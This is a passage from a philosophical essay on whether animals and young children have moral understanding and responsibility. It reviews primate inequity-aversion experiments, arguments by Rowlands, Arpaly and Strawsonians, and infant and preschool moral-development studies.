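De Waal thought apes offered stronger evidence because they fit their help to what the other animal needs. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame and gave up. Her nephew Jakie then took it down and set it upright in front of her. De Waal inferred that Jakie understood what she was trying to do and wanted her to succeed. This is a single observation, but a chimpanzee that only wanted to escape another's distress would have had little reason to keep the tyre upright.

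Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of concern counts as moral if the animal cannot reflect on it. Either way, it does not require the concept of a wrong. The experimenters had put the wet rats in the water, but nothing suggests that the rats who rescued them blamed the experimenters.

### Unequal rewards

In an experiment published in 2003, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal tested whether capuchin monkeys have a sense of unfairness. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns handing a token back to an experimenter for food. In some sessions both got cucumber. In others, one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, while the other still got cucumber for the same work. The monkeys on cucumber then refused more often to hand back the token or accept the food, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins object to getting less than another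 monkey for the same effort.

The original results came from only five monkeys, all female. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* that the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage next door. The monkeys may simply find cucumber less appealing when they can see a grape.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the animals might be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them the better food and didn't. They tested this explanation, known as social disappointment, with chimpanzees that always got the worse food. Either a person or a machine handed it out, and the better food went either to a partner or to an empty space. The competing explanations predict different patterns of refusal:

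| What makes the animal refuse | When it should refuse most |
|---|---|
| It expects the better food because it can see it | Equally often in all four situations |
| It is disappointed in the person | When a person hands out the food, with or without a partner |
| It objects to getting less than its partner | When there is a partner, whether a person or a machine hands out the food |

The chimpanzees refused the food more often when a person handed it out, and having a partner made no difference. This is consistent with their being disappointed in the person. If so, they had expectations about how the person should treat them but were not comparing their food with anyone else's.

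*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled the original data from 23 experiments, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 trials in which an animal could accept or refuse an offer. The odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got a better deal, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.72, so the difference could be due to chance. The odds were about 1.7 times as high when the animals could see a person handling better food or a partner eating it, and that difference was statistically significant.

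In the most informative comparison, the animals' odds of refusing were almost exactly the same whether a partner got the better deal or the animals merely saw the better food (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.41). In similar experiments, people refuse more often when someone else gets the better reward than when they only see it.

The interval is still consistent with a moderate effect, and averaging over many species could hide an effect in one. Ritov and colleagues could not get the data from seven other eligible studies, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They also left out experiments that did not record a simple acceptance or refusal, including all the experiments on dogs, which have often reported inequity aversion. Their analysis shows that the famous method has not produced reliable evidence of inequity aversion, but it does not rule out that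 some animals have it.

Bonobos may be an exception. Radovanović and colleagues tested six of them with tokens and combined the results with those of an earlier experiment, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. Both foods were visible throughout, so the sight of a grape alone could not explain a difference. The odds that a bonobo would hand back the token were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when its partner got something better.

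Radovanović and colleagues then repeated Engelmann's experiment with bonobos. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the better food to a partner, which fits inequity aversion and not disappointment in a person. But when a person gave the better food to a partner, they refused no more often than when there was no partner, although inequity aversion predicts that they should. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three of the bonobos worked with the machine, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

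Even a clear result would show only how the animal expects to be treated itself. An animal that objects only when it gets the smaller share may care more about the food than about fairness. Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2010 that chimpanzees sometimes refused a grape when their partner got only a carrot. Greed is a less likely explanation for this, but the chimpanzee was still one of the two parties. An animal that judged fairness would also object when one stranger gave another less than its fair share.

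### Thieves, bystanders and norms

Researchers have studied bystanders to find out whether animals object to how others treat each other. In an article that Musschenga discusses, Claudia Rudolf von Rohr, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik distinguished reasons why a bystander might react when an adult attacks an infant. It might respond only to the infant's screams, as it would to any loud alarm. Or it might have some understanding of the infant's distress and who caused it, and feel something like indignation at the attack. The three researchers thought that apes might be capable of the second response, but that only humans share their indignation, knowing that they condemn the act together.

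In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested how chimpanzee bystanders react to theft. One chimpanzee could take food from another, and a third could then open a trapdoor so that the thief lost the food. Dominant chimpanzees punished thieves this way when the stolen food was their own, but not when it belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative. There was therefore no sign that they objected to theft as such.

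However, a chimpanzee's failure to punish is weak evidence about what it thinks. Priya's friend, for example, may call the manager a thief but do nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be less eager to punish on behalf of strangers than researchers once believed, and that their readiness varies between cultures. Some philosophers also doubt that a device like the trapdoor can detect all the ways a chimpanzee might show disapproval.

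Musschenga adds that a norm can be social even if only the victim protests. When a stranger climbs over his garden fence, he says, he may be the only one who shouts, but his neighbours tacitly approve of his shouting and would do the same if it were their fence. The chimpanzees that punished thieves may likewise have been enforcing a norm that the whole group accepted. But while the neighbours can tell us they approve, with chimpanzees we would need some other sign, and Riedl's experiment did not provide one.

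The clearest case of punishment by a third party comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. The cleaners prefer to eat the client's mucus, which harms the client. When a female cleaner eats mucus, her male partner chases her. In 2010 Nichola Raihani and colleagues reproduced this in the laboratory with plates of food instead of clients, and took the plate away if the female ate the tastier food. The males chased females that did so. But the male loses his own meal when the client leaves or the plate is removed, so although he is not the victim, his behaviour is not evidence of disinterested judgement.

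In 2015, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant. The chimpanzees looked at these films for longer than at films of adults fighting or of chimpanzees hunting monkeys, and the researchers suggested that they might have noticed a violation of a norm against harming infants. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a judgement about a case that does not affect the animal. But an animal may stare at something because it is strange, just as people slow down to look at car crashes without thinking that anyone has done wrong. The films also did not generally make the chimpanzees more agitated. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees might save their emotional reactions for events in their own group, but the result also fits plain curiosity.

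Evan Westra and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers should look for animal norms in the behaviour of communities rather than in the minds of individuals. They define a social norm as a pattern of behaviour that members of a community conform to because others reward conformity or penalise deviation. Under this definition, punishment by bystanders is only one way to maintain a norm, and acceptance into the group may be another. In one zoo, female chimpanzees had a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which slowed them down. Of two females that joined the group, one took up the walk, and she later seemed better integrated than the other. The group may have rewarded her conformity, or she may have been more sociable to begin with, and so both copied the others and made friends more easily.

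The definition also makes marching a norm among Mormon crickets, which travel in swarms and eat those that fail to keep moving. Westra and colleagues accept this because they think very different minds can sustain norms. Their definition is reasonable for studying groups, but we can't infer from a norm in a group of animals whether any of them thinks in terms of right and wrong. To establish moral intelligence, we would still have to find out what an individual chimpanzee understood when it saw another break the norm.

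### A new kind of theft

No study has yet shown an animal applying an abstract moral concept to an unfamiliar kind of case. Each experiment used only one kind of wrong or misfortune, such as a shock, a soaking, a worse reward or a snatched piece of food. A chimpanzee that punishes another for pulling its food away may have the concept of theft, or may just get angry when food it was about to eat disappears.

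A test of the concept would have to vary what the theft looks like. A researcher would first need bystanders that reliably objected when one chimpanzee snatched another's food. She could then show them two chimpanzees working together for a reward that one keeps for itself and, as a harmless comparison, a chimpanzee snatching back food that another had just taken from it. If the bystanders objected to the withheld share but not to the recovered food, they would be responding to something more abstract than snatching. Riedl's chimpanzees did not meet the first requirement, because they did not act against even the plain theft of another's food.

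There is little reason to assume that apes are incapable of the abstraction itself. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" could match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair, and a mismatched pair with another mismatched pair, even though the objects in one pair were unlike those in the other. It remains unknown whether any ape can apply this ability to what one animal owes another, because researchers have not yet properly tested it.

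## Can an animal act for moral reasons without reflecting on them?

An animal with no abstract idea of theft or fairness might still do a good thing for a good reason. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Good Dog?*, Mark Rowlands describes Eleanor, a dying elephant matriarch who could no longer stand. Grace, an elephant from another family, pushed her back to her feet and tried to get her to walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace shrieked, kept trying to lift her, and stayed beside her for another hour. If a woman did this for a dying neighbour, we would say that she acted out of compassion. Many philosophers refuse to say the same of Grace because they think a moral agent must be able to examine its own motives and ask whether it should act on them.

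This requirement, the reflection condition, differs from moral intelligence. Someone could recognise theft in any form, and reliably leave other people's things alone, without ever examining her own motives. A manager who constantly examines his motives might still fail to see that shortening an employee's timesheet is theft.

### Versions of the reflection condition

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary follower of Kant, distinguishes wanting something from knowing that one wants it. A hungry dog sees a sandwich as something to eat. A person does too, but she is also aware that she wants it and that this is moving her to take it, so she can ask, "But should I?" Korsgaard calls the ability to guide one's actions by the answer "normative self-government", and she thinks only humans have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monkeys and dolphins seem to keep track of how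 uncertain they are, which is a simple kind of self-monitoring. But a monkey can tell that it is unsure of an answer without asking whether its fear is a good reason to run.

In Aristotle's version, from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a person acts virtuously only if he knows that the act is virtuous, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Rowlands takes this to mean that the person must do the act because it is virtuous. Beth Dixon argued along similar lines in 2008 that animals have compassion only in a thin, non-moral sense. In her view, moral compassion includes a judgement about whether the feeling is properly directed, for example whether the sufferer deserves kindness. Grace presumably made no such judgement about Eleanor.

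David Hume and Adam Smith based morality on feeling, but their accounts also require a kind of impartiality that animals may lack. Hume thought that a feeling of approval becomes a moral judgement only when we take up a general point of view. I may hate my enemy's courage because it threatens me, but I can call it a virtue once I set my own interests aside. Smith held that we judge morally when we try to feel as an impartial observer would. De Waal made a similar point when he doubted that chimpanzees judge actions that do not affect them.

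All these philosophers can allow that good people often act without thinking, because they require only that a person be able to reflect on his motives. A man who runs into a burning house to save a baby does not stop to inspect his motives, but he could, and on another occasion he might.

*Morality and Rationality*, an essay in the journal *Zygon*, argues that moral action requires deliberation about reasons, though this may be very quick. Its example is two mice, Tom and Becky, who are trapped in a hole. Tom brings Becky food and water until they escape. The essay points out that we judge people by their reasons, so a politician who saves a child for the television cameras does not deserve the same credit as someone who does it for the child's sake. It also follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in what they are doing, and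 adds that praise and blame presuppose a choice. Since the essay holds that deliberation requires language and symbolic thought, it concludes that Tom is not a moral agent.

The last part of this argument leaves out a premise. Tom might see something good in bringing Becky food without being able to compare that with other reasons for acting. The essay can exclude him only if acting for a reason requires being able to weigh it against others, which the defenders of animals deny.

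Some philosophers think the reflection condition confuses what justifies morality with what it takes to have moral motives. For Kantians, reflection explains why moral obligations have authority over us. But a person can be moved by a stranger's distress without knowing why morality has authority, just as she can count her change without knowing what makes arithmetic true.

### Rowlands's attack on the condition

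In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Rowlands traced the condition to a chain of assumptions that he found in both the Kantian and the Aristotelian traditions:

1. A being that cannot scrutinise its motives has no control over them.
2. If it has no control over a motive, it makes no sense to say that it ought to act on the motive or ought to resist it.
3. A motive is moral only if the being that has it ought to act on it or ought to resist it.
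4. Animals cannot scrutinise their motives.
5. Therefore, animals have no moral motives.

Rowlands accepts that animals cannot scrutinise their motives, but he denies that scrutiny explains control. Suppose he sees a dog lying unconscious in the road, feels inclined to help, and asks himself whether he should. Asking gives him control over the inclination only if he controls his answer. Psychologists have found that surroundings can sway people's answers to such questions without their noticing. If he needs a second act of scrutiny to control the first, he will need a third to control the second, and so on without end.

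The regress shows that scrutiny can't be the source of all control. A Kantian could accept this and still say that scrutiny adds to the control we have. A woman who can ask whether her anger is justified has a way of stopping herself that a dog lacks, even if she did not choose how good she is at answering. But the argument needs the stronger claim that a being without scrutiny has no control at all, and that seems false, since a chimpanzee can hold back from grabbing food while a stronger chimpanzee is watching.

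Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, uses this point to defend animals differently from Rowlands. She argues that animals can unconsciously select from different motives, which gives them enough control to act morally, but that they don't understand enough to deserve praise or blame. An example might be a dog that stays with an injured companion when it also wants to flee the traffic.

Rowlands instead argues that "ought" does not always imply control. A smoker who cannot quit still ought to, in the sense that quitting would be prudent. In the same way, he says, a dog ought to help its injured companion because that would be good, whether or not the dog can control what it does. But in this sense rain also "ought" to fall on a parched field, and nobody thinks that rain has moral motives. Rowlands therefore has to explain how the goodness of an act could be part of what moves an animal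 to do it.

### Moral subjects

He does so with a theory of emotions. As *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) reconstructs it, Rowlands counts an emotion as morally laden if it is about something and some moral claim must be true whenever the emotion is not misguided. Grace's distress was about Eleanor, and the matching claim is "this creature's distress is bad". If Eleanor had only been rolling in the mud, Grace's distress would have been misguided. Grace does not have to think the claim, or even be able to. Her emotion only has to track the claim's truth, through some mechanism that reliably upsets her when others suffer and moves her to help.

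Rowlands calls a being with such motives a moral subject. It is sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, and this sensitivity sometimes moves it to act. To be a moral agent, it would also have to understand what it is doing, what the likely consequences are, and how to evaluate them. He allows that this understanding comes in degrees, but thinks animals have so little of it that we should not call them moral agents.

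The theory makes it easier for an animal to count as acting morally, but not every rescue counts. If a rat frees its soaked cagemate only to calm itself, its emotion may track something bad, but the rat isn't trying to change what is bad for its cagemate.

### The child's scribble

Tom Sorell debated the theory with Rowlands on the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas. In the first part of *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Sorell argued that morality requires the right results for the right reasons. A clam may save a smaller sea creature by getting in a crab's way, but it does not act in order to save a life, and it would be a joke to call it a hero. Rowlands replied that Sorell was an intellectualist who thought only beings able to describe themselves in moral terms could act for moral reasons.

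Sorell denied this. He said that a person can act for reasons she cannot state, or is not even conscious of, as long as those reasons produce her behaviour. He imagined a five-year-old whose scribbles happen to look like a proof in formal logic. If the child does not understand questions about the marks and says nothing that suggests mathematics, we have no reason to think he is proving anything. Similarly, Sorell argued, an animal's behaviour may match what a moral reason would produce without the animal having any such reason.

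Comparing a rescue to a child's scribble that looks like a proof shows why a single rescue is not enough to infer a moral motive. The comparison is a weaker objection to Rowlands's theory, which requires a reliable connection and not just a resemblance. If the child filled a hundred pages with valid proofs, and stopped whenever the next line did not follow, we would no longer call it scribbling. But it might still not be reasoning, since a pocket calculator reliably prints correct sums without understanding arithmetic. Reliability rules out coincidence, but Rowlands also needs the animal's emotion to be a reason for which it acts, not merely a cause that produces good results.

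Sorell suggested testing whether a hungry monkey refuses food to spare another monkey a shock, whichever monkey is in danger and whatever the food. If it does, he would accept this as evidence of a kind of solidarity, even though the monkey can't talk about solidarity. If its refusal depends on which monkey or which food it is, the refusal may have another explanation. The rhesus monkeys in Masserman's experiment don't clearly pass this test, because they were more likely to hold back if they knew the other animal. But many people would also give up more for a friend than for a stranger, and we don't conclude that they care nothing about their friends' pain. A monkey that spares only its companions may still have a moral motive, though one that extends only to them.

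Sorell also asked how Rowlands could rule out the selfish-gene explanation that animals help each other because they are related. That might explain why the motive evolved, but not what the motive is. Parents' love for their children also helps spread the parents' genes, but a mother who stays up with a sick child is usually thinking about the child.

### Huckleberry Finn

People can also act well while thinking they are acting badly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the slave's owner. He decides he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak.

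Nomy Arpaly argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves praise because he is moved by the same facts that make helping Jim right, namely that Jim is a person and his friend. She distinguished between responding to what makes an act right (concern for morality *de re*) and responding to the thought that it is right (concern *de dicto*), and held that Huck does only the first. Arpaly thought Kant was mistaken to give moral credit only for acting from duty, since people have done terrible things while thinking they were right.

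Zoë Johnson King objects that Huck does the right thing by accident, because he does not realize that he is doing something of the right kind. Arpaly's supporters can answer that it is no accident, because Huck's concern for Jim would lead him to protect Jim in many other situations.

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, argue that anyone who praises Huck should be willing to praise some animals. They compare a woman named Angel, who went back into a burning building for her children, with a cat named Scarlett, who did the same for her five kittens. Both rescued their young and were badly burned. On Arpaly's account, someone deserves praise for a right act if they did it for the same reasons that make it right. It was right to save the kittens partly because they would otherwise have been hurt or killed, and that seems to be part of why Scarlett saved them. Borchert and Dewey admit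 that nobody saw the rescue firsthand, and they use the story only to illustrate their argument.

Arpaly herself would not extend praise this far. She doubted that a dog's mind could track things like respect for persons or even friendship, and thought that calling a dog vicious for ignoring moral reasons would be like calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler. Borchert and Dewey reply that an animal doesn't need all of these concepts. Dogs treat their companions differently from strangers, and a cat can at least track pain, which matters morally if anything does. If Arpaly required an animal to think of friendship just as people do, she would bring back the kind of intellectual requirement she rejected for Huck.

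But unlike Scarlett, Huck can ask whether he ought to do something, and this difference matters to a Kantian. He thinks at length about whether he ought to turn Jim in, but gets the answer wrong. His case shows that someone can deserve praise without acting on the thought that an act is right, but not that someone could deserve it without being able to have that thought. Borchert and Dewey could answer that Huck's reflection pulled him away from his good act, so it is hard to see why we should require it before giving him credit. This answer seems right for a single act of kindness.

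Even if Scarlett deserves praise for saving her kittens, that does not make her a full moral agent. Borchert and Dewey themselves say that animals with fewer moral concepts can be responsible for fewer things. There are many acts, such as fraud and breaking promises, that nobody could praise or blame Scarlett for.

### Resentment and quality of will

Most discussions of whether animals could be responsible for their acts start from P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses.

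Strawson thought we suspend these attitudes towards some people and take an "objective" attitude instead, trying to manage, treat or train them. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) lists the people he exempted, including young children and people with compulsions or "insanity", and infers that he would have exempted animals too. He did not think the line was sharp. He wrote that parents treat a small child with a shifting compromise between the two attitudes, because the child is gradually becoming able to take part in human relationships.

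Others have applied his idea to animals. If good will is concern for what actually matters, rather than for morality as such, then Grace showed good will towards Eleanor. Delon reports that Jennifer Lynn Burgis and Asia Ferrin have both argued that animals can show good will in this sense. Ferrin thinks that any animal capable of empathy can act for moral reasons.

This creates a dilemma for Rowlands, who holds that animals can act for moral reasons without being responsible. Delon argues that if Grace's concern really was moral, then on the quality of will theory she was responsible for what she did, and she was a moral agent as well as a moral subject. If her concern was too thin to make her responsible, then Rowlands is claiming less than he seems to when he says that she acted for a moral reason. In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring thinks that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral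 reasons but do not act for them. She also thinks he sets the standard for responsibility too high, because he confuses moral agency with an ideal of moral autonomy that only some people can aim at.

Rowlands defends his category with the case of Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, two ten-year-old English boys who abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. Under questioning, they revealed that they had planned to kill a child that day. Rowlands thinks they were too young to be morally responsible, but that it would be absurd to deny that their motives were evil. Delon replies that a court did convict them, and that if their motives were evil, the quality of will theory implies that they were at least somewhat responsible. He adds that we may judge children's motives partly to teach them, and that this would not be a reason to judge a chimpanzee's motives.

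Delon's dilemma depends on the quality of will theory, as he acknowledges. Wallace thinks it is fair to hold people to a demand only if they can grasp the reasons for it, and someone who agrees can keep Rowlands's category. Grace may have wanted Eleanor to get better without being able to grasp that anyone could demand this of her. Delon suspects that any strict standard of responsibility would bring back the chain that Rowlands attacked, but grasping the reasons for a demand is different from scrutinising one's own motives. Rowlands can therefore use Wallace's principle to argue that Grace is not a full moral agent because she lacks moral intelligence, without having to say that scrutiny gives control.

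### Duane and Lola

Wrongdoing is a harder test than kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an incident that Carl Safina described in 2020. Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, used to lead females away from the group to dominate and mate with them. When he tried this with a female called Lola, she misunderstood and presented herself for mating on the spot. After repeatedly failing to get her to follow him, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Safina thought Duane had killed her in a frustrated rage, since it makes no sense for a male to kill a fertile female.

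A man who killed a woman in such a rage could not excuse himself by saying his feelings had overcome him. Chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many of the results of their actions, so defenders of animal responsibility ask why Duane should be excused when the man is not. On the quality of will theory, Duane seems to have shown at least indifference to Lola's welfare.

How much ill will Duane showed depends on what he understood. He could presumably see that he was hurting Lola, but we cannot tell from the incident whether he foresaw that she would die. The man would also have understood that she had a claim against him, whereas we have no evidence that Duane could. This does not make what happened to Lola any less terrible. On Rowlands's view, we can say that Duane had a bad motive without blaming him for it.

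### Would animals deserve punishment?

Rowlands worries that if animals could be blameworthy, we would have to return to the medieval practice of putting them on trial. People kill dogs that have killed children, but they usually justify this by appealing to safety rather than guilt. The objection is that if it would be absurd to punish Duane, he cannot have been responsible.

Shupe (2021), in *Punishing Moral Animals*, assumes retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs. On that view, if some animals are moral agents, some of them will deserve punishment in certain circumstances, and Shupe explores the idea that humans are best placed to give it. Someone who finds this incredible could reject retributivism, as many people do for human offenders, instead of concluding that no animal is a moral agent.

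Some people do believe that animals can deserve punishment. In *Judging the Goring Ox*, Goodwin and Benforado (2015) asked people about animals that had attacked humans. They chose animals because people often want to punish human criminals partly to deter others, and that motive doesn't apply to animals. The greater the loss participants saw in an attack, the more strongly they believed that the animal deserved to die. They also thought the "guilty" animal deserved death more than an almost identical innocent one of the same species. These answers make it harder to treat the absurdity of punishing animals as a premise everyone accepts, though they don't prove that any animal deserves to die.

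Another reply separates deserving blame from being a suitable target of it. Borchert and Dewey make this distinction for praise, arguing that whether an act is praiseworthy is a separate question from whether anyone should praise the animal. We can likewise judge that a foreign government is mistreating its citizens without thinking that we have the right to step in. But this distinction would at most explain why humans should leave Duane alone, not whether he deserves anything.

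Borchert and Dewey also suggest that animals may deserve praise more readily than blame. A lion must kill to live, so it has no acceptable alternative, and it would be odd to say that it does wrong. Praising elephants that help each other raises no such difficulty. The suggestion is plausible for predators but does not apply to Duane, who did not need to kill Lola to eat.

Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce would limit responsibility to an animal's own community. Duane might then be answerable to other chimpanzees, by whatever standards they have, but not to us. This avoids the trials, but if responsibility stops at the edge of the species, we cannot praise Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, for picking up an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and protecting him from the other gorillas. As Rowlands points out, it also becomes unclear on what grounds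 we could criticise people for how they treat animals.

Ferrin's better reason for not punishing animals is that they could not understand why we were doing it. Yet this reason also counts against holding them responsible. Wallace would say that if it is unfair to punish Duane because he can't understand what he did wrong, it is also unfair to resent him. Defenders of animal responsibility can avoid this conclusion only by agreeing with Scanlon and Talbert that blame does not have to be fair.

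Following Watson's distinction between two faces of responsibility, Delon suggests that animals may be open to judgements of character, such as "brave" or "cruel", without being accountable to anyone for what they do. Watson would not have gone so far, because he thought such judgements apply only to beings that can adopt and pursue ends. Delon answers that moral subjects can do this, if Rowlands is right about them. He also warns that people slide easily from judging an animal's character to blaming it, which could seriously harm the animal. He cites work by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, however intelligent or sentient they think those animals are.

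Dogs are the animals people most often hold to account. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that we should hold a well-trained dog accountable to some extent if it bites a child, because it can reliably follow rules of good behaviour. But training alone can produce that reliability, and an owner who scolds the dog may just be training it further. There would be no point in scolding the dog if it were about to die and could learn nothing more, whereas a dying man who had hurt the child could still owe her an apology.

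## When do children grasp moral concepts, and when are they held responsible?

A parent who scolds a toddler usually expects the child to understand someday what it did wrong, unlike someone who scolds a dog. Nailer recalls that his elder daughter often asked why she got into trouble for things that her little sister could do freely. He told her that her sister was just a baby, which satisfied neither of them. A better answer would identify the abilities that the elder girl had and the baby lacked. Psychologists have been trying to identify them for about a century, and lawmakers have had to decide when to hold children responsible before that work was finished.

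### Piaget and Kohlberg

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began the experimental work with *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He asked children to teach him marbles and to tell him where the rules came from, and he told them pairs of stories. In one story, John opens a door without knowing a tray of 15 cups is behind it, and breaks them all. In the other, Henry breaks one cup while trying to get at the jam when his mother is out. Many of the younger children thought John was naughtier because he had broken more cups, whereas children of about nine or older usually named Henry. Piaget concluded that young children think adults have set the rules permanently and judge an act by the damage it does. He thought they came to care about intentions and fairness mainly by playing and arguing with other children, who could not simply overrule them.

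Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended this work from the 1950s onwards. He gave boys aged 10 to 16 dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. He described six stages of moral reasoning. People at the first two stages think about punishment and then about what they will get in return. At the middle two, they think about other people's approval and then about law and order. At the last two, they appeal to rights that any fair society would protect and then to universal principles. Kohlberg placed most children under nine at the first two stages.

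Most developmental psychologists now think that Piaget and Kohlberg underestimated young children. On their accounts, a five-year-old understands theft little better than a dog does, as something that leads to a scolding. But both men relied on what children could put into words, and Kohlberg asked about dilemmas that no child has faced. The highest stages of Kohlberg's scale may also partly reflect a particular kind of education. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found that the lower stages appeared almost everywhere, but hardly anyone in traditional village societies reached the highest ones.

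### Infants who prefer helpers

Babies seem to prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them, even when the babies themselves are unaffected. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a character with eyes trying and failing to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it down from above. When offered the helper and the hinderer, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer. De Waal doubted that chimpanzees make such judgements, so it would be remarkable if babies could.

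In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf pointed out that the climber had bounced up and down after reaching the top, so the infants might just have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, as if it wanted to get there.

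A much larger study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), did not find the preference. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents used the same procedure to test 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and analysed the data from 567 of them. Among the infants who saw characters help or hinder a climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Other infants saw a lifeless object on the hill instead of a climber, and 55.85 per cent of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

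*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that followed this failure, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers and estimated that 64 per cent preferred the kinder or fairer character (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68). It found no evidence that researchers had held back disappointing results, but effects were smaller in larger studies, so the true figure may be lower. Results also differed between live puppet shows and films, which may matter because the 37 laboratories used films.

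Any preference that infants do have for helpers is easily disrupted by the kind of mixed record that adults have to judge all the time. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 141 infants films over the internet in which a puppet lost its ball and another puppet either returned it or took it away. The infants looked longer at puppets that always helped than at puppets that always hindered. When the puppets acted out of character once, after behaving consistently four times, the infants favoured the more helpful one in only one of the planned analyses. When the exception came first, they showed no sign of a preference.

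The youngest participants were five days old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed newborns two films side by side. In the helping film, one grey ball pushed another up a slope, and in the hindering film, it pushed the other ball down. The babies looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering film for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping film. A second group of 18 gave almost the same result. Other newborns saw the same pushes applied to a ball that never moved by itself, and showed no reliable preference overall. But the groups were small, and in the first experiment the difference appeared only on the first viewing. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether such early responses are moral or merely social.

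*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* offers a social explanation in which infants take helping as a sign that two characters are close, not that the helper is good. Even if an infant did like the helper for helping, that would not mean the infant thought the hinderer had done wrong, just as people can prefer cheerful colleagues to gloomy ones without thinking that gloom is wrong.

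### Rules that a teacher cannot cancel

Once children can talk well enough, researchers can use Turiel's questions to find out whether children think an act is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked these questions of 44 American preschoolers aged two and a half to nearly five. She showed them pictures of ten misdeeds. Some, such as hitting, shoving or taking someone's apple, harmed another child. Others, such as not sitting on the rug at story time or not saying grace before a snack, broke a school custom. She also asked how much punishment each act deserved.

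The children thought the harmful acts were more serious and deserved more punishment. They were also more likely to say that these acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, and wrong in other places. In 1990 Smetana and Judith Braeges found that children just over two did not yet draw this distinction, but that those approaching three had begun to. This is strong evidence against Piaget's view that young children treat every rule as an adult's command, but weaker evidence of moral intelligence, because preschoolers are already familiar with hitting and snatching. They know how it feels to be hit or to have something snatched from them, and adults talk to them differently about a child who is crying than about one who isn't sitting on the rug.

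### Protests on behalf of other people

Three-year-olds also object when someone else breaks a rule. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed children an invented game called "daxing", in which the player pushed a block across a board with a stick. A puppet then announced that it was going to dax, but tilted the board to make the block slide. Many three-year-olds told the puppet that this was not how to do it. They objected much less if the puppet had not said it was daxing. Two-year-olds also reacted to the mistake, but seldom in terms of what the puppet should do.

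In 2011, Federico Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello showed children a character taking an object for himself or trying to throw it away. The object belonged to the character, the child or somebody else. Both two- and three-year-olds often protested when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more when the character took somebody else's property than when he took his own. So by about three, children object on other people's behalf as well as their own, and they respond to ownership, which isn't visible in the object itself.

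Katrin Riedl tested whether chimpanzees punish thieves, and later she and her colleagues gave children a similar task. In their 2015 experiments, three- and five-year-olds could stop a puppet from keeping things that belonged to another puppet. Unlike the chimpanzees, the children intervened as readily for someone else as for themselves, and the three-year-olds preferred returning the things to the victim over just taking them away from the other puppet. But the children did not distinguish between the ways the victim had lost its things. They may have wanted to put right the loss without seeing theft as different from other causes of loss.

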